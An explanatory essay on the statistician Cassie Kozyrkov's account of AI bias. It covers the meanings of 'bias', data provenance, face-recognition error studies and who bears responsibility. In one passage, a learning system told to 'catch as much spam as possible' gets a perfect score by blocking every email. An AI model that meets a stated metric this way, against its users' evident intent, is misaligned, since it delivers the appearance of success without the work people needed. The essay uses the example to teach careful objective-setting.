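# Cassie Kozyrkov on data quality, bias and responsibility in AI

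## Who is Cassie Kozyrkov, and what does "bias" mean in this work?

Cassie Kozyrkov is a statistician and data scientist who grew up in South Africa, worked at Google for about ten years, and was the company's chief decision scientist until 2023. Outside Google she became known for short, humorous essays that explain statistics and artificial intelligence (AI) to people who run organisations. She repeatedly argues in them that AI systems repeat the patterns people choose to show them, so when a system treats some group badly, the people who built and launched it are at fault. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what "bias" means, and Kozyrkov counts ten meanings of the word.

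### Career, readers and dates

Kozyrkov has a degree in economics from the University of Chicago, a master's in mathematical statistics from North Carolina State University and a partly completed doctorate in psychology and neuroscience from Duke University, according to Jones (2023), in *Google's 'chief decision scientist' explains why she left the company*. According to a speaker biography from her time at Google, *Cassie Kozyrkov*, she joined the company as a statistician in 2014 and became chief data scientist in 2016 and chief decision scientist in 2017, though Jones dates the last role to 2018. She now runs an advisory firm, Kozyr. A more recent biography, INFORMS's *Cassie Kozyrkov*, credits her with training more than 20,000 Google employees and founding the field of "decision intelligence". Calling her the founder is too generous, since the computer scientist Lorien Pratt also developed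 and promoted the idea, and co-wrote a paper on designing business decisions as early as 2008.

Kozyrkov (2019) defines decision intelligence, in *Entering the Era Of Decision Intelligence*, as "the discipline of turning information into better actions at any scale". It combines data science with the social and managerial sciences, so that before anyone analyses data, a team asks whether its chosen measure rewards the behaviour it wants (a question for economists) and whether its goal is ethical (one for philosophers). A "decision" here is any selection between options by any entity, so a computer makes one when it labels a photograph as cat or not-cat, and a person makes another when working out whether to launch that system. But Kozyrkov keeps the title "decision-maker" for the person who frames the problem and writes the objective, which is the score or goal that a system is built to do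 well on. Responsibility therefore lies with a person by definition, even when a machine makes the decision.

Kozyrkov writes mostly for managers, and also for the data scientists who work for them. O'Reilly's *Make data science more useful*, a podcast from her time at Google, presents her as helping data scientists connect their work to their organisations' core business. At a London conference covered in HR Magazine's *Cassie Kozyrkov*, she told her audience that they could use a microwave without knowing how to build one, and that firms should hire people skilled at deciding what the machine is for. This audience explains why her essays contain little mathematics and few citations. A reader who wants evidence for a claim about bias usually has to find it elsewhere.

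Google, which develops and sells AI systems, employed Kozyrkov when most of the essays appeared. Her Medium profile gave her Google title and added "All views are my own", but she told Jones that outsiders sometimes took her opinions for the company's. A non-disclosure agreement still kept her from discussing decisions she had helped make there. A company that sells tools benefits if responsibility falls on whoever uses them, and in London Kozyrkov told a room of customers that how they used AI was their responsibility. But the essays also hold builders responsible, which would include Google, and she repeated that view as she was leaving the company. Her present business benefits from it too, because a firm that believes its leaders' choices are the problem has a reason to pay for advice on choosing. These interests do not make the claim false, but they make outside evidence more valuable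 than another essay by her.

Other sites reposted Kozyrkov's essays, sometimes under new titles, so dating them takes some care. *The simplest explanation of machine learning you'll ever read* came out on 24 May 2018. On 27 September that year, the site Experfy carried *Machine learning: Is the emperor wearing clothes?*, which explains the technique by sorting wines into tasty and not so tasty. *What Is AI Bias?*, the essay with the ten meanings, is undated in Towards Data Science, but its sequel refers back to it. Experfy dates the sequel, *AI Bias And What You Can Do About It*, to 13 August 2020, but the site TOPBOTS ran an essay with the same opening on 11 July 2019, titled *Pay Attention to That Man Behind the Curtain*. The list of meanings is therefore probably from the first half of 2019 or earlier. TOPBOTS also ran *How to Prevent Embarrassment in AI* on 11 July 2019, and the introduction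 to decision intelligence had appeared by 6 August. All these essays predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Kozyrkov's posts from 2024 include *Why We Urgently Need AI Control Systems*.

### Programming with examples

Kozyrkov's writing about bias rests on her definition of AI. In ordinary programming, a person works out the steps of a task and writes them as instructions, whereas with AI the person supplies examples and software derives the steps from them. In *The simplest explanation of machine learning you'll ever read*, Kozyrkov joked that statisticians would have named machine learning "The Labelling of Stuff using Examples". She knows that academics argue over what counts as AI, but is content to follow industry, which mostly uses the term for a type of machine learning.

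Sorting photographs shows the difference. A programmer writing rules for recognising a cat might start with pointed ears and whiskers, but a fox has both, and a sleeping cat may hide its face. Instead, the programmer can gather several thousand photographs and have people label each one "cat" or "not-cat". These labelled photographs are the training data, the examples in which the system finds patterns. Someone must also choose the objective, and the simplest is the share of photographs that the system labels correctly. The software starts with a formula that uses many adjustable numbers to turn a photograph's pixels into a label. It repeatedly tries the formula on the training data and changes the numbers to improve the score. The final formula, called a model, can then label photographs that nobody has labelled.

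Suppose that 95 of every 100 training photographs show no cat. A formula that labels every photograph "not-cat" will score 95 per cent and find no cats. The software has worked correctly and done well on the objective it was given. Someone who wanted to find cats should have given missed cats more weight in the score or collected more pictures of cats. These choices about the goal and the examples are made outside the software's code.

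Kozyrkov uses temperature conversion to explain which problems machine learning is for. Someone who does not know how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but has a table of matching readings, can look up each answer. Better, that person can work out the formula from the table and write a short program. Machine learning suits problems where the facts are only partial, the data contain no perfect formula (no one has an exact one for "cat", for example), and a person would rather have software produce a decent solution than invent one.

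The definition still describes how developers give a chatbot's underlying model its abilities, by training it on examples. It is a less accurate description of how people use the model than it was in 2018, because a person who types a request into a chatbot is giving it instructions in plain words.

### Ten meanings of one word

In *What Is AI Bias?*, Kozyrkov complains that people in machine learning borrow jargon from other fields, sometimes without checking what the words meant there. The list in Towards Data Science gives ten meanings of "bias". Five matter little here: a constant term inside a neural network, a fixed voltage in an electronic circuit, the undue influence of past conditions on present decisions (as with infrastructure), the name of a place in West Virginia, and the name of several ancient Greeks. The other five all come up in disputes about AI.

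Statistical bias is error that falls consistently in one direction. Statisticians call the quantity they want to know the estimand, here θ, and the procedure that guesses it from data the estimator, here T. Writing E for the average over many repetitions,

bias = E[T] − θ

variance = E[(T − E[T])²]

Kozyrkov illustrates bias with an archer whose bow has a badly adjusted sight. A perfect archer with that bow hits below the bullseye every time, which is high bias. Arrows scattered all over the target are high variance. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance, but the two need different fixes. Averaging a thousand arrows removes nearly all the scatter but leaves the average as far below the bullseye as before, so more data of the same kind will not remove a bias.

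A system that is biased in this sense can still be better than an unbiased one. *Algorithmic Bias*, a University of Illinois course text, describes a weather forecast that always gives the average temperature. It would be very inaccurate but unbiased, because it would be too hot as often as too cold. A forecast that was always within 3°F of the truth but never too cold would be accurate and highly biased, and most people would prefer it.

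Sampling bias is a mismatch between the people or cases in a dataset and the population it is meant to represent. A firm's data has sampling bias if the firm wants to know what all its customers think but asks only those who phone to complain. The problem is in how people collect the data, and it can cause statistical bias in what they calculate from it.

For psychologists, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rationality in a person's thinking. People accept a good-enough answer to save effort. Kozyrkov observes that this helped when people faced lions, but it works less well in some modern settings. Her usual remedy is to set the criteria for a decision before seeing the information. For example, someone trained this way decides the most they would pay for a ticket before looking up the price. In AI projects, the people most exposed to cognitive bias are those who judge whether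 a system works well enough to launch.

Kozyrkov says most AI experts use "algorithmic bias" to mean that a computer system reflects the implicit values of the humans who created it. She asks in parentheses whether that isn't true of everything humans make, and in the sequel she calls the definition "problematic" for that reason. Her complaint is fair, because a definition that covers every piece of technology cannot pick out the faulty ones. Not all experts use the term this way, though. The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines algorithmic bias as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal performance or outcomes connected with attributes such as race or gender. This definition doesn't depend on what the makers valued, and an investigator can check for bias by measuring how the system performs for different groups. It also covers unequal results that reflect nobody's values,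 such as those of a team that never thought to check.

The last meaning is the one Kozyrkov thinks most people have in mind. It is the way past experience distorts how a person perceives and reacts to information, especially when this leads the person to treat others unfairly. Some people use "bias" as a synonym for prejudice.

Her best-known sentence on the subject, "Bias doesn't come from AI algorithms, it comes from people", concerns only these last two meanings. That restriction appears in the body of the essay, but not where the sentence is set on its own line as a slogan or where the sequel quotes it. With the restriction, the sentence is close to true by definition, because one meaning refers to the values of human makers and the other to human experience. Without it, the sentence is a claim about where unequal results come from, which definitions cannot settle.

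### Biased in one sense and not in another

A hypothetical employer has for years paid men £50,000 and women £45,000 for the same job. It trains a system on its complete payroll to predict new recruits' salary offers. The system predicts £50,000 for men and £45,000 for women, which is exactly right on average, so it has no statistical bias. The payroll includes every employee, so there is no sampling bias either. But if the employer used these predictions to set salaries, it would continue the old prejudice, and by the encyclopedia's definition the system shows algorithmic bias.

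The obvious fix is to have the system give £50,000 for everyone. That is £5,000 too high every time as a forecast of what this employer pays women, so the fix introduces statistical bias where there was none. But £50,000 is the correct estimate of what the job is worth, and by that measure the original system was the biased one. Whether the system is biased depends on the estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate, which a person has to choose.

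This is why a paper that promises to fix bias may disappoint. Kozyrkov imagines a reader who expects an emotional discussion of injustice and discovers, several pages in, that the paper is about statistical bias. The researchers haven't misled anyone by the standards of their field. But they may have improved a forecast without reducing the unfairness the reader cared about or, as in the payroll case, made it match an unfair record more closely.

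Two lawyers, Emory and Grossman (2026), have since sorted out the same confusion for courts in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, which reduces the meanings to three main groups. Discriminatory bias is harmful or unfair treatment of protected groups, and in American law it includes both deliberate discrimination and neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects. Statistical bias includes sampling problems, faulty measurement, inconsistent labels and outdated patterns. Positive-tendency bias, as they call it, is a system's useful leaning towards the results it is meant to give, such as an autocorrect program's tendency to choose "the" over "teh". They use the example of a die weighted to land on six to separate this useful leaning from discrimination. A gambler who uses the die secretly is cheating, but pupils may use an identical one without wronging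 anybody if their teacher has promised the whole class better marks for rolling sixes by any creative means. An investigator who tested only the die could not tell which case it came from.

The lawyers' scheme is more practical than Kozyrkov's list because it starts from what a court would have to decide. But Emory and Grossman go too far when they write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. The payroll system is a counterexample unless one first changes what the system is supposed to estimate. Their claim that curing statistical bias does not automatically cure discrimination is more defensible.

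Positive-tendency bias also shows that the list of ten has no entry for the preferences a learning method needs in order to learn. If every cat in the training photographs is on a sofa, "cat" and "sofa" fit the examples equally well, and so do countless stranger rules. The software can settle on one only because its design favours some kinds of rule over others. Computer scientists have called this a bias since at least 1980, when Tom Mitchell argued that no program can generalise without it. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review from Morgan State University, includes it by defining bias as the violation of whatever standard of symmetry applies in the context, which leaves open whether a given bias is bad. The review treats a bias as unacceptable when it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly or breaks a valid rule of reasoning. Kozyrkov's statistical and sampling biases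 fall under the first criterion, prejudice under the second and cognitive bias under the third. The preference for one kind of rule over another need not fall under any of them. But it is a bias in the algorithm, so two teams that trained different algorithms on the same photographs could get different answers about the sofa.

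## How does unsuitable data produce a harmful system?

Kozyrkov gives the example of a system trained only on data from residents of one country, although its users live all over the world. She tells the builders to "expect a mess", because the system will treat everyone else more sloppily than that country's residents.

Suppose an American firm wants software that reads handwritten numbers on order forms. It collects forms from its own offices, which are close at hand. The software adjusts its formula until it reads these forms well, and on most of them a 1 is a single downward stroke. Many people in continental Europe begin a 1 with a long upward stroke, which makes it look like an American 7. The training data contained no such 1s, so reading them as 7s never lowered the formula's score. The firm tests the software on more American forms, finds few mistakes and starts selling it in Germany,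 where the software reads an order for 100 chairs as an order for 700. The code has no bug and works well for the American customers, but it makes errors for people whose style of handwriting was missing from the data.

### How an average hides a group

A dataset often includes some members of a group, but too few. In an invented example, group A makes up 90 per cent of the data and group B the other 10 per cent. The system gets 2 per cent of group A's cases wrong and 12 per cent of group B's.

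average error = (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 12%) = 3%

If half of the system's actual users belong to each group, the average is much higher.

average error = (0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 12%) = 7%

The system has not become worse for anyone. Group B's error rate was also 12 per cent during testing, but the average hid it because only one test case in ten came from group B. Of the 30 errors in 1,000 test cases, 12 affected the 100 people in group B.

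Training itself can make results worse for the smaller group. Suppose the software also tried a formula that got 3 per cent of group A's cases wrong and 7 per cent of group B's. Its average error on the training data would be 3.4 per cent, so software built to minimise the average would reject it for the formula that averages 3 per cent. But if users were split evenly between the groups, the rejected formula would be better, with an average error of 5 per cent instead of 7.

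A small group may also have too few examples to show the software how much its members vary. In *Responsible Data Management*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and colleagues consider an American hiring system. If 2 per cent of its training examples are African Americans, who make up 13 per cent of the population, the group is under-represented. But if 0.2 per cent are Native Americans, that may be too few even if it matches their share of the population, because the system may ignore them as outliers. So a dataset can have the same make-up as the users and still serve some of them badly. In the invented example, group B's error rate would still be 12 per cent if group B were also 10 per cent of the users.

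### Who collected the data, and why?

A team that uses someone else's dataset may not know who is missing from it. Kozyrkov discusses this in *All about data provenance*, published in Towards Data Science. Data provenance means who collected a dataset, why, and what they or others did to it afterwards.

Primary data are observations that a team collects itself, so it can control their quality. Inherited data come from someone else. They save time and money, but Kozyrkov compares them to an inherited toothbrush, which people use only when desperate. Data also differ in purpose. Captured data are created for a particular analysis, and they work best when the new user has the same question as the original collector. Exhaust data are a by-product of other activity, such as the logs a website keeps for fixing faults. Kozyrkov thinks exhaust data are good for inspiring new ideas but a "nightmare"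 for statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions about a wider population. For example, a job site's log records who clicked on an advertisement but contains little information about suitable people who never visited the site.

*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an influential early collection of training photographs, shows why the collector's purpose matters. Its makers took captioned pictures from Yahoo news stories, which was an easy way to find many photographs of named people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, 77.5 per cent of the images showed men. News editors had picked the pictures to illustrate stories and had no reason to make them representative of humanity.

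Kozyrkov also distinguishes raw data, which nobody has altered since collection, from processed data, which somebody has cleaned or transformed. Suppose a colleague sends her a dataset with people's weights in a column confusingly named "wlb". If the colleague replaces it with a column called "weight_kg", Kozyrkov calls this "polite" processing, because it makes the data easier to use and loses nothing. If the colleague instead replaces it with a yes-or-no column called "is_overweight", the weights are lost. With a cutoff of 80 kilograms, for example, people weighing 81 and 140 kilograms would both be a "yes" and someone weighing 79 would be a "no". Kozyrkov could not change the cutoff or tell whether the colleague had taken height into account. The column contains the colleague's opinion of what counts as overweight, even though it looks like a measurement, and any system trained on it will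 reproduce that opinion.

She therefore prefers to receive raw data with the code that processes them, so she can change the processing if she disagrees with it. Processed data are mainly useful when the raw dataset is too large to handle, or when there are legal or privacy reasons to hide part of it.

Even routine data cleaning can harm a group. Stoyanovich and colleagues describe a fictional data scientist, Ann, at a site that matches people with jobs. Some applicants leave "years of experience" blank, and Ann's software fills each gap with the most common answer. She assumes the gaps are random, but older applicants leave the box blank more often because they fear age discrimination. The software therefore records less experience than they have, and the site offers them lower-paid jobs.

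### Testing the mechanism on faces

Face analysis has given researchers an unusually good chance to measure who bears a system's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two existing collections of test faces were unsuitable, because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. The researchers instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. These were the error rates in 2017:

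| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21 per cent of the people tested but accounted for at least 61 per cent of each system's errors. A buyer who saw only the "Everyone" column might have thought that Microsoft's system was right about 94 per cent of the time for any user. The Face++ results for men are less impressive than they look, because nearly all of that system's errors were women labelled as men, and a system that labels people "male" too often will rarely misclassify a man.

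Differences between the photographs might have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and included people with lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. But none of the companies disclosed its training data, so the researchers could not show why the systems misclassified some groups more than others.

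These systems are now out of date, but the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that found large differences in the software British police were using to search the Police National Database. Police ran about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The task differs from guessing gender, so the figures do not measure whether the technology has improved since 2017. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and gives each possible match a similarity score. Police can set a threshold below which it returns no match.

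The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. To measure false matches, it searched for volunteers who were not in the database, so that any match was wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for White people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people understated the rate for women.

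At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches. But it found the right person in only about 92 per cent of searches for people who were in the database, down from 99 per cent, and in only 87 per cent of such searches for Black people. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the training data. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

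The laboratory also calculated how the mix of people police search for would affect the false matches. With equal numbers from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the people whom the software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to follow arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and White men's rose from 4 to 29 per cent. As in the invented example, where 3 per cent became 7, the change in the mix altered the result while the software stayed the same.

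Such gaps are not inevitable. In March 2026 the laboratory reported on another system, Corsight's Apollo 4, which compares faces in live video with a watchlist. It found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it examined, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The Home Office has also bought a replacement for the older police software and says the new software can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

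It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap comes from training data. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates missed matches, which depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, from false matches, which differ between groups even when the photographs are good. It lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of the difference in false matches. There is good evidence for this. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Western face-recognition systems have done better on White faces and East Asian systems on East Asian ones, and that Microsoft greatly reduced its errors on darker-skinned women after *Gender Shades* by balancing its data.

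But some experiments with balanced training data have still produced unequal results, and less balanced data has sometimes produced fairer ones. Images can also differ between groups when the numbers are equal. In one collection with the same number of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces, the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. Severe imbalance clearly does damage, but the makers of current commercial systems mostly keep their training data secret, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap it explains.

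A false match becomes harmful when someone acts on it. By March 2026, the Federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police also steered the victim towards identifying Gatlin, so better training data might not have prevented the arrest.

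### Accurate records of an unjust world

Face recognition has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Better photographs of more people should therefore make a system more accurate. In hiring and pay, the records can be correct and still be a bad guide to what an employer should do, as with the payroll that accurately recorded lower salaries for women.

Stoyanovich and colleagues compare data to a reflection in a mirror. The reflection may be distorted because the mirror is flawed, as when a dataset includes too few women, because the world itself is distorted, or both. Nobody can tell which by looking only at the reflection. For example, American racial groups have different average scores in the mathematics section of the SAT, a university admissions test. Given the same scores, an employer who thinks they mostly measure academic potential may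 use them as they are, while one who thinks they largely reflect family income and paid coaching will want to correct or ignore them.

Better sampling fixes only unrepresentative data. Suppose managers give top ratings to 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women for equally good work. An employer trains a system on 1,000 of these ratings to predict which applicants will do well, and it favours men. Using a million ratings would make the system reproduce the gap more precisely, and including equal numbers of men and women would not remove it. The employer needs a better measure of good work or a deliberate correction to the ratings, and either requires a judgement that the managers were wrong.

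This case fits Kozyrkov's account awkwardly. She compares datasets to textbooks, which reflect their authors' biases. Here the prejudice comes from managers who never thought of themselves as authors, and the clerk who compiled their ratings may have copied every one correctly. Comparing the make-up of the data with that of the applicants would not reveal the prejudice either.

The system can also make future data worse. If managers trust it and hire mostly the men it recommends, the next set of records will contain even fewer successful women. A system trained on those records will be affected by both problems, too few women and unfair ratings of the women included.

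### Does bad data always matter?

Programmers summarise much of this as "garbage in, garbage out". Benn Stancil, who writes about data analysis, challenges the rule in *Does data quality matter?*, an essay on generative AI. He argues that ordinary analysis is arithmetic, so a single wrong number makes a total wrong, while a language model or music generator works more like a very loose average of everything in its training data. Leaving a few songs out of the data for an imitation of the rapper Drake probably wouldn't change the result noticeably. ChatGPT's training data included Reddit, which is not a clean source, and the programming assistant Copilot's included beginners' code. Stancil accepts that better data make a better model, but thinks the connection is looser than companies selling data-quality tools suggest.

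Randomly scattered labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If someone mislabels 50 of 1,000 cat photographs at random, the software will still learn what most kinds of cat look like from the other 950. But if the 50 mislabelled photographs are all the ones of black cats, the software will learn not to label black cats as cats. This is a statistical bias, so adding more photographs labelled the same way will not fix it. Most of the failures in this section are of this kind.

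Stancil's music example also depends on music having no correct answer. A listener cannot say that an imitation of Drake is incorrect, whereas Gatlin could say he was not the man in the photograph. Stancil accepts that a company still needs accurate data when a language model makes routine operational decisions, such as which customers to email.

The rule also doesn't define garbage. *Data Quality Awareness*, a June 2026 survey by Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, describes data quality as "fitness for use", so it depends on the task. Reddit is a good source of informal English but a poor source for a company's accounts. The American order forms were excellent data, but they became unsuitable when the firm began selling in Germany.

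## Does AI bias come from people or from machines?

The American order forms became unsuitable because somebody decided to sell the software in Germany. Kozyrkov thinks human decisions lie behind every biased system. She argues for this in Towards Data Science's *What is bias?*, the essay with the ten meanings of the word, and in its sequel. She doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

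1. A machine-learning algorithm is a tool that continues the patterns in its training data. It has no opinions of its own.
2. People make the training data.
3. People also choose the system's goal and the standard it must meet before launch.
4. Therefore, bias in an AI system comes from people.
5. Therefore, people cannot pass responsibility for it to the machine.

Kozyrkov compares datasets to textbooks because both have human authors. A pupil who learns from a prejudiced author's textbook may pick up the prejudice, and few people would blame the pupil. Kozyrkov thinks an algorithm deserves even less blame because, unlike a pupil, it has no opinions that might lead it to object to the book.

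People can influence a dataset they create without being prejudiced. In the sequel, Kozyrkov uses a photograph of bananas in a shop from Google's training course on fairness. She expects most readers to describe it as "bananas", without mentioning the colour or the roll of plastic bags. Someone from a planet where all bananas are blue might write "yellow bananas". When a company pays people to label photographs, the labels will reflect habits like these.

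Some readers objected to Kozyrkov's view, saying that bias comes from data. She answered that both sides could be right, "because people make the data". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks of data as a natural resource, but it doesn't settle where bias begins. The people who made the data got their habits from parents, schools and employers, so the causes can be traced further back. The best reason to stop at the dataset's makers is that they can explain their choices and choose differently next time, which is a reason to hold them responsible whatever the original cause.

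The argument's conclusion about who is responsible for AI bias could be true even if its conclusion about what causes the bias were false. A factory owner, for example, may be responsible for a boiler explosion caused by a hidden flaw in the metal.

### Two choices instead of 10,000 instructions

In the Towards Data Science essay *Forget the robots! Here's how AI will get you*, also undated, Kozyrkov asks which dangers are unique to AI. She replaces "AI" with "technology" in a World Economic Forum list of nine ethical issues. Eight of them, including bias, still make sense, so she considers them old problems. The ninth is the humane treatment of AI, which she likens to the psychology of pet rocks. She thinks the danger AI adds is "thoughtlessness enabled".

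Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps. In traditional programming, a person has to think about every one of them. Programmers can reuse each other's work, for example by joining 50 ready-made pieces of 200 steps each, but somebody still had to write each piece. In machine learning, software works out the steps. Kozyrkov says this leaves people with only two real instructions to give: which examples to use and which goal to pursue. She doubts that whoever is in charge will put 5,000 instructions' worth of thought into each.

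Her example of a careless goal is "Catch as much spam as possible". A programmer given this goal will build a sensible filter, because they already know that genuine messages should get through. A learning system has only the stated goal, and it can get a perfect score by blocking every email.

With some invented numbers, it is possible to see what the manager left out. Of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam. Filter A catches 392 of these but also blocks 3 genuine messages. Filter B catches only 300 but blocks nothing genuine. On the stated goal, A scores 98 per cent, B scores 75 per cent and blocking everything scores 100 per cent. To do better, the manager has to decide how many spam messages are as bad as one lost genuine message. If that number is w, then

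penalty = spam let through + (w × genuine messages blocked)

The penalty is 8 + 3w for filter A, 100 for filter B and 600w for blocking everything. If w is 10, filter A is best, with a penalty of 38. If w is 50, its penalty rises to 158 and filter B is best. Software can calculate the penalties, but a person has to choose w, and someone waiting for a job offer will want a higher w than someone who mostly receives newsletters.

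This makes bias a failure of leadership as well as of individuals. A prejudiced labeller spoils the labels he or she writes. If the project leader never has anyone look inside the dataset, that prejudice and everyone else's get into all the system's decisions, even if the leader has none. Kozyrkov defines AI bias in this essay as "inappropriate examples, never examined", which describes negligence. She wants organisations to choose their project leaders carefully and train them.

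People choose more than the goal and the data, as Kozyrkov's own sequel shows. They also decide whether the task is worth doing, where to use the system and how well it needs to work. These further choices support her case, because each gives a leader another chance to notice that the goal or the data were wrong.

### Can training make a bias worse?

Algorithms can make a system more biased than the data it learned from. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues found this in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of software that labels what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. In the training photographs of cooking, 33 per cent of the cooks were men, but when the trained software labelled other photographs of cooking, it identified only 16 per cent of the cooks as men.

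A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the software cannot tell the cook's sex in 100 blurred photographs, of which 67 show women. If it labels them at random in the same proportions as the training data, it will be right about 56 per cent of the time:

(0.67 × 0.67) + (0.33 × 0.33) ≈ 0.56

If the software labels every cook "woman", it will be right 67 per cent of the time. Training that rewards correct labels will therefore favour "woman" whenever the picture is unclear. If half the photographs were blurred, and the software labelled every cook in those "woman" and the rest correctly, the share of cooks labelled "man" would fall from 33 to 16.5 per cent. The software in the study was more complicated, but it too could gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer.

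Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured a similar effect in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). People looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time, although only half the sets were sad. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time. Other people who then worked with the network became more likely to answer "sad" themselves.

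In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), the psychologist Tessa Charlesworth says she thinks that optimisation, which adjusts a system to improve its score, can amplify the bias in its data, though she too used to think algorithms passed that bias on unchanged. Kozyrkov's description of algorithms as "simply tools for continuing the patterns you show them" is therefore too simple. Some of the bias in the cooking labels was not in the training data, and there is no reason to think that anybody wanted it.

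The best reply on Kozyrkov's behalf is that people chose the objective that rewarded the exaggeration, and could have chosen another. Zhao's team added a rule that kept the software's ratio of men to women close to the ratio in the training data. The rule reduced the amplification by 47.5 per cent in one labelling task and 40.5 per cent in another, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Charlesworth's colleague William Brady gives a commercial example. A social media company that optimises for engagement will promote emotional and moralising posts, because people respond to them. When Brady's team tested an algorithm that reduces the influence of extreme users, total engagement was slightly lower, but people said they enjoyed the platform more. A company that keeps the old algorithm after seeing such a result has made a choice, even if it never wanted to make its users more polarised.

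This reply is a better defense of the conclusion about responsibility than of the one about causes. It also means developers have to do more than the textbook comparison suggests, because a team could examine every photograph in its dataset and still miss a bias that appears during training.

### Which people?

In the sequel, Kozyrkov writes that ideas such as justice and fairness are "the responsibility of all of us, together". But someone who loses a job because of a faulty system needs someone specific to complain to. Saying that bias comes from people is too vague unless it identifies who could have prevented the harm.

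The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doesn't discuss Kozyrkov in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), but he shares her view that the algorithm is the wrong place to look for fairness. He would examine the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including who sets its goals, how far its staff can depart from the algorithm's result and whether the person affected can appeal. He calls such an organisation an "algorithmic bureaucracy". It can treat people unjustly even when its algorithm has the same error rates for every group.

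Some employers use software that scores applicants' video interviews. Journalists found that one product, Retorio, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If bookshelves raised men's and women's scores equally, an auditor comparing the sexes would find nothing wrong. Narayanan writes that companies advertise that their products pass bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them. The harm comes from an employer's decision to buy an unproven product, and someone looking for prejudiced individuals could easily miss that.

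An appeal can protect someone even if nobody has established what caused the mistake. Narayanan points to governments that used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on the basis of flawed data and without a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. He also describes companies that sell a tool as fully automatic and then, when it makes mistakes, point to small print requiring a human to make the final decision. Such a company could agree that people are responsible and still place the blame on a junior official at the customer's office.

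Kozyrkov has a partial answer, because her definition of a decision-maker puts more responsibility on some people than on others. In a mid-2025 interview with Jon Fortt, *How AI can make us better decision-makers, with Cassie Kozyrkov*, she said that most of a top leader's job is working out how to delegate decisions. A chief executive need not settle the details of an AI system's cybersecurity, but the organisation must make sure that someone competent does. An investigator could use this to find out who was assigned to check the data, or whether leaders had assigned nobody.

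But Narayanan doubts that a decision-maker can always write a good objective in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract and instead discover them by comparing particular policies. The manager with the spam filter may not know what w should be until she sees which messages each filter blocks. She would then need to revise the goal as she went along, however carefully she had thought about it at the start.

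Other choices are beyond any manager's authority. Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain areas, and reporters found in 2016 that a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half a White resident's. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it continues old racial inequalities, but he thinks how far one company should have to make up for them is a question for democratic politics. A better-trained leader at Amazon might have noticed the gap sooner, but would have had no special right to decide how large a gap was acceptable.

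### Kozyrkov on chatbots and human judgement

Generative AI has made it even easier to be thoughtless. Kozyrkov told Fortt that a data science team used to need weeks or months to answer a manager's question, which gave the manager time to realise that it was the wrong question. A chatbot answers almost at once. She also warned that people who take their values and goals from a chatbot are getting an average of the internet, or perhaps the values of the engineers who designed the chatbot.

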